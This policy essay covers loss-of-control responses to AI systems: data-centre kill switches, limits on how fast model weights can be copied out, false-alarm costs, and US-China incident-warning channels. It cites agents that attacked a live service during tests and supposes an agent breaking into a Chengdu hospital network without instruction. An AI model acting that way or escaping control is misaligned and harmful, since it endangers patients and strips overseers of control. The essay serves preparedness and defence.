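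Much less work deals with what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework with two parts, response and resilience. Response means containing the system and neutralising the threat, while resilience means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that a failure to contain it does less damage. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience on the grounds that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life. A hospital that can work on paper for two days, for example, depends less on how quickly others respond.

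The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers five warning levels to help officials decide how alarmed to be. At level 0, nobody has seen any sign of a loss of control. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems in real use. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale because the agents were running in a research environment but damaged another company's live service. It would rank higher on a scale based on where the effects appear than on one based on where the model runs.

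*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities include AI security incidents in their general emergency planning, alongside natural disasters and other national emergencies. In September 2024 an international group of experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services that December and the final version in September 2025.

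With a general system, officials already know whom to call and who is in charge. But the Chinese guide, like the 2023 rules on generative AI, covers services, while both of OpenAI's incidents began in internal tests. A written plan is also little evidence that a local official would report bad news quickly. *Loss of control* has degrees, and in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers should prepare for them now, with tools they already have.

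Exercises can test a plan before it is needed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour discussion exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and a second exercise that September. In January 2025 it published a playbook that drew on both. The playbook lists what companies should tell the agency and each other, but sharing the information is voluntary. Participants in such exercises know they are being tested, so it would be cheaper and more revealing to send an agency an unannounced email like OpenAI's at 2.42 a.m. and time the answer.

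### An off switch for data centres

If a model were doing serious harm, the data centre's operator or electricity supplier could cut the power. In Texas, a 2025 law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for disconnecting them remotely when the grid runs short. Legislators wrote it to prevent blackouts, but it shows that remote disconnection needs no unusual technology. However, most data centres have batteries and diesel generators that take over when the grid fails, so an effective switch would have to cut these off too, or disconnect the chips themselves.

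The side effects of a shutdown depend on the site. If a data centre built to train one company's models were shut down, the company would lose the work done since the last snapshot. Shutting down a cloud company's site could also interrupt hospital records, payments and government websites. To stop one model and leave the rest of the site running, an operator needs an up-to-date list of which machines run that model. OpenAI's nine days suggest that even a leading developer may not have such a list.

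A shutdown switch can't stop a copy of a model on someone else's computers. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte model could be copied out of the building four times in the hour that OpenAI's new targets allow for an alarm and a decision. At 100 megabits a second, a single copy would take about 22 hours. Limiting how fast data can leave therefore helps as much as having a much faster response team, and it works even when nobody is awake. Most developers could do this only for the machines that hold model weights, because customers need fast connections.

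Once a copy has left, the team would have to find whoever is running it. A large model needs a few dozen chips, so the copy would probably run on rented or hijacked servers. Cloud companies could search for it and shut it down. If someone publishes the weights, thousands of people may have them within a day, and the only defence left is to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

### False alarms and abuse

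A team that stops too little lets damage happen, and one that stops too much soon loses the cooperation of developers. As a rough rule, stopping is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the emergency is real, L is the damage that a stop would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping for nothing. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour. Pausing a test on 100 chips for a day then costs $4,800, while switching off a data centre with 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million, not counting its customers' losses.

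| | Damage of $10 million | Damage of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one test for a day | Stop if p is above 0.05% | Stop if p is above 0.00005% |
| Switch off the data centre for a day | Stop if p is above 48% | Stop if p is above 0.05% |

On these numbers, staff should pause a single test on slight suspicion. Even if OpenAI's staff had seen only a 1% chance of serious trouble on 27 June, a pause would have lost them little. This is harder to do across many runs, because false alarms add up. If a monitor covers a billion runs and wrongly flags one in a million, staff have to check 1,000 false alarms, which takes 500 hours at 30 minutes each. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, they need 50,000 hours, or almost 30 years of one person's work. They would then start dismissing alarms without looking closely, including the real one.

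Some official advice already favours speed. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, tells boards to accept that internet services may be briefly unavailable while staff fix flaws quickly. It also wants one named executive to be accountable for AI risks, which would help organisations make decisions as well as assign blame.

The right-hand column of the table is more troubling. If an official believes billions of dollars or many lives are at stake, a chance of one in 2,000 is enough to justify switching off a large data centre. The public can't check such an estimate, and a government could use it as a pretext to silence a company it dislikes or help a competitor. A foreign state could also trigger a shutdown by faking an alarm or breaking into the switch.

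Legislators could make the power harder to abuse by tying the length of a pause to the strength of the evidence. A duty officer might order a 48-hour pause on suspicion, giving the company written reasons at once. In June Anthropic had only spoken evidence to respond to. Only a court could extend the pause, after hearing both sides, and the state would compensate the company if the alarm turned out to be false. The order should require as little as possible. If a developer has to save a snapshot and pause but keeps its model, it loses a few days of computing when an order is mistaken. An order to delete the model would destroy months of work and the evidence that investigators need to find out what happened.

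## How could rival governments warn each other in time?

A national emergency team can stop an AI system in its own country, but the damage may be abroad, where another government is trying to identify the cause. If the two governments are rivals, the affected one may mistake an accident for an attack. States have faced this problem with nuclear weapons, warships, reactors and epidemics, and they usually agreed to warn each other only after a delay or a collision had frightened them.

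### Earlier agreements on warnings

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Two days later Khrushchev used Moscow radio to announce that he would withdraw the missiles, because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic note. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, or "hotline". It carried typed messages, so each leader could write in his own language and the other had time to think. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American planes were flying towards the ship.

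The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 addressed situations where a delay of minutes could matter. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and in 1967 a US destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement gave captains standard signals for announcing dangerous manoeuvres on the spot. Officers of both navies also met every year to review complaints.

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union took almost 68 hours to announce it. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months of the explosion, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

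In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that are staffed day and night and exchange messages in a standard format. Under New START alone, they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in about twelve years, or almost six a day, so their staff would already know the procedure in an emergency.

The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, have the most precise trigger. A state has 48 hours to assess whether an urgent event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours.

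| Agreement | What triggers a message | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A leader's decision | None | The other leader |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | A manoeuvre or exercise that endangers ships | At once, or days ahead for exercises | Nearby ships and naval attachés |
| Nuclear accidents, 1986 | A release that could matter for safety in another state | "Forthwith" | The states at risk and the IAEA |
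| Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Events listed in treaties | 24 hours ahead for a long-range missile launch | A permanent office |
| Health regulations, 2005 | Two of the four answers are yes | 24 hours after the assessment | The WHO |

### Unanswered calls and late reports

A hotline between governments helps only if both sides answer it. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and for hours the US ambassador in Beijing could not reach senior Chinese officials. The two defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. American officers tend to see such a call as a way to calm a crisis, while China has treated it as something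 the other side has to earn.

A message can also get lost after it arrives. Norway told Russia weeks in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the warning did not reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike.

Governments report late because reporting early can harm them. The WHO learned of the first Covid-19 cases from a public website on 31 December 2019. It asked China about them the next day and received an answer on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations allow only 24 hours for a first reply. South Africa reported the Omicron variant much faster in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. An AI company or government that promptly reports an accident could face similar penalties.

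### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but there was no follow-up. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold new talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared the details before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Bessent said they had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48.

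The two governments published their terms on 25 and 26 September. Bessent added to them in his speech of 10 November:

| | White House | Chinese government | Bessent in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | A dialogue on "superintelligence" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits | Also testing before release and human judgement |
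| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents | For serious incidents involving a government's own models |
| Next meeting | By November | In November | At or around the Shenzhen summit |

The two official texts hardly differ except in the name, but an official who takes "super intelligence" literally might decide that an accident with an ordinary agent does not count. Bessent's version covers a narrower range of incidents but a broader agenda. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), China's public summary mentioned neither testing before release nor human authority over important decisions.

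None of these versions sets a deadline or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The Chinese and American texts promise a channel but are less detailed than the 1986 convention, which at least lists the facts a state must report. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

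### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover an air-defence system that picks its own targets. The last would allow a commander to approve an operation once and let machines make the remaining decisions.

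According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes this understanding. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reports that, in the Chinese account, Xi called for better communication to prevent security risks and for AI to stay under human control at all times. That account does not refer specifically to military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

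Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but better documented agreement in November 2024, when both governments stated in writing that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding may go further, but it is currently known only from one American official's description.

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November, but no public account of a meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Neither government had announced whether the incident channel was running, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин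 посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu without being told to. It gets in at 2 a.m. on a Saturday in December, when it is 1 p.m. on Friday in Washington. Thirty hours later, on Sunday morning, the hospital's records system fails and doctors start turning ambulances away.

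As Bessent describes it, the American government does the reporting because the model is American. But it can only report what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. In the Medicare case, even a perfect line of communication to Canberra would have made little difference during the twelve weeks before OpenAI wrote its email.

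The hospital may notice the intrusion first, as Hugging Face did. Chinese investigators would then see an intruder on rented servers without knowing whose model it was, and would want to ask Washington. They could use the "communication channel" to ask, but no published term obliges anyone to answer. Under the health regulations, the WHO can ask a government about a rumour and expect a first reply within 24 hours. The American and Chinese governments could give each other the same right.

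**What is the threshold?** Triolo expects that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects alerts to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the Chengdu case, Triolo's threshold is met at 2 a.m. on Saturday and Chan's at 8 a.m. on Sunday, and a warning in the thirty hours between could have kept the ambulances running.

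A low threshold would produce many alerts about harmless break-ins, and governments might be reluctant to admit so many. But the Risk Reduction Centers handled almost six messages a day. The two governments could report minor cases in routine notices and mark the dangerous ones as urgent. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

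The hospital needs to know when the agent entered, which accounts it used and whether it is still running, but not how the company trained the model. Chan suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

Governments could also compare clues without revealing them. They could exchange hashes of stolen login credentials, like those that linked the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, and look for matches. This is safe for long random keys but not for IPv4 internet addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer could hash them all to find the one that matches.

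Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks, but neither the US Treasury nor a vice premier's office is an obvious place to analyse a hacked server at night. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. They would have to work around the clock, because nine to five in Beijing is 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. in Washington. If the American alert went out an hour after the break-in to a Chinese office that was closed until nine on Monday, it would go unread for 54 hours, and by then the hospital's records would have been down for more than a day.

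A reply that only confirms receipt does not help the patients. The American side would have to make the company stop every copy of the agent and tell Beijing when it had done so. The Chinese side would need to preserve the hospital's logs and, ideally, refrain from any counterattack for an agreed period. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice or shared understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

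The terms would also have to specify whether an alert counts as an admission of guilt. If Chinese courts could use an alert against the company, it would have a reason to report late. If sending an alert gave the company immunity, the hospital might never be compensated. One solution is to keep the alert out of court but let the hospital prove its case with other evidence.

The bilateral channel would not help if the hospital were in Manila, because in an outage across several countries, the other countries would depend on what Washington or Beijing chose to pass on. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British foreign intelligence service MI6, proposed a hotline between the West and China on 5 December, partly because nobody may know the cause when services fail in several countries at once. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China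 is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An international office that forwards alerts, as the WHO does, would reach more victims, but each extra recipient makes a government more careful about what it reports.

### When an alert is a lie, or does not come

A state that deliberately attacked a hospital could report a runaway AI agent and blame a company, so the victim has to judge how far to trust an alert. Once a warning channel exists, silence after an incident also means something different, because the other state could have sent an alert.

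As an illustration, suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that the break-in is a deliberate American attack. They expect the United States to report 80% of real accidents, and to disguise 10% of attacks as accidents. If an alert arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 3%

If no alert arrives, it rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53%

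Silence is more alarming when a channel exists than when there is none, although the company may simply not have noticed anything. If the attacker sent false alerts 80% of the time, officials would learn nothing from either an alert or silence, and the chance would stay at 20%. Governments can limit the first problem by quickly sending a message that says "we are checking", before anyone knows the facts. They can limit the second by sharing logs that the victim can compare with its own, which makes a false story harder to maintain.

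An honest alert also gives a rival sensitive information. The sender reveals that a company has lost control of a model, and the victim's reply may reveal a weakness that exists in hundreds of other hospitals. The former American officials in Chow's article recommend the dialogue partly because it gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Beijing can read that recommendation too. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information. The victim could withhold the details of a flaw until it has fixed it, unless the other side needs them to stop the agent.

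### A step towards a treaty, or a substitute for one?

In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology hope that regular contact will help in a crisis. The hotline's history fits this hope, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement. But the Cuban missile crisis had made both agreements more attractive, so the hotline may not have led to the treaty.

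The Risk Reduction Centers are better evidence. They opened in April 1988, two months before the INF Treaty took effect, and then carried the messages that this treaty and its successors required. An AI channel could grow similarly, from incident alerts to notices about large training runs. Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This partly overlaps with Bessent's agenda, which includes testing before release.

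A channel can also let governments show progress while avoiding the harder decision to limit anything. Trump, who wanted to leave AI as it was, could agree to it for that reason. The Incidents at Sea Agreement made encounters safer while both navies kept building ships. But a channel replaces a treaty only if governments could otherwise have agreed on one. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, the realistic alternative to the channel was no agreement.

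A greater danger is that the channel will close when relations worsen. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI talks depend on trade negotiations, because the same officials lead both and, according to United Daily News, prepared the November round within their trade consultations. When the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry said this ran counter to what the two leaders had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The channel would be safer if each side had a permanent technical office and promised in writing to keep talking during disputes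 over trade or Taiwan.
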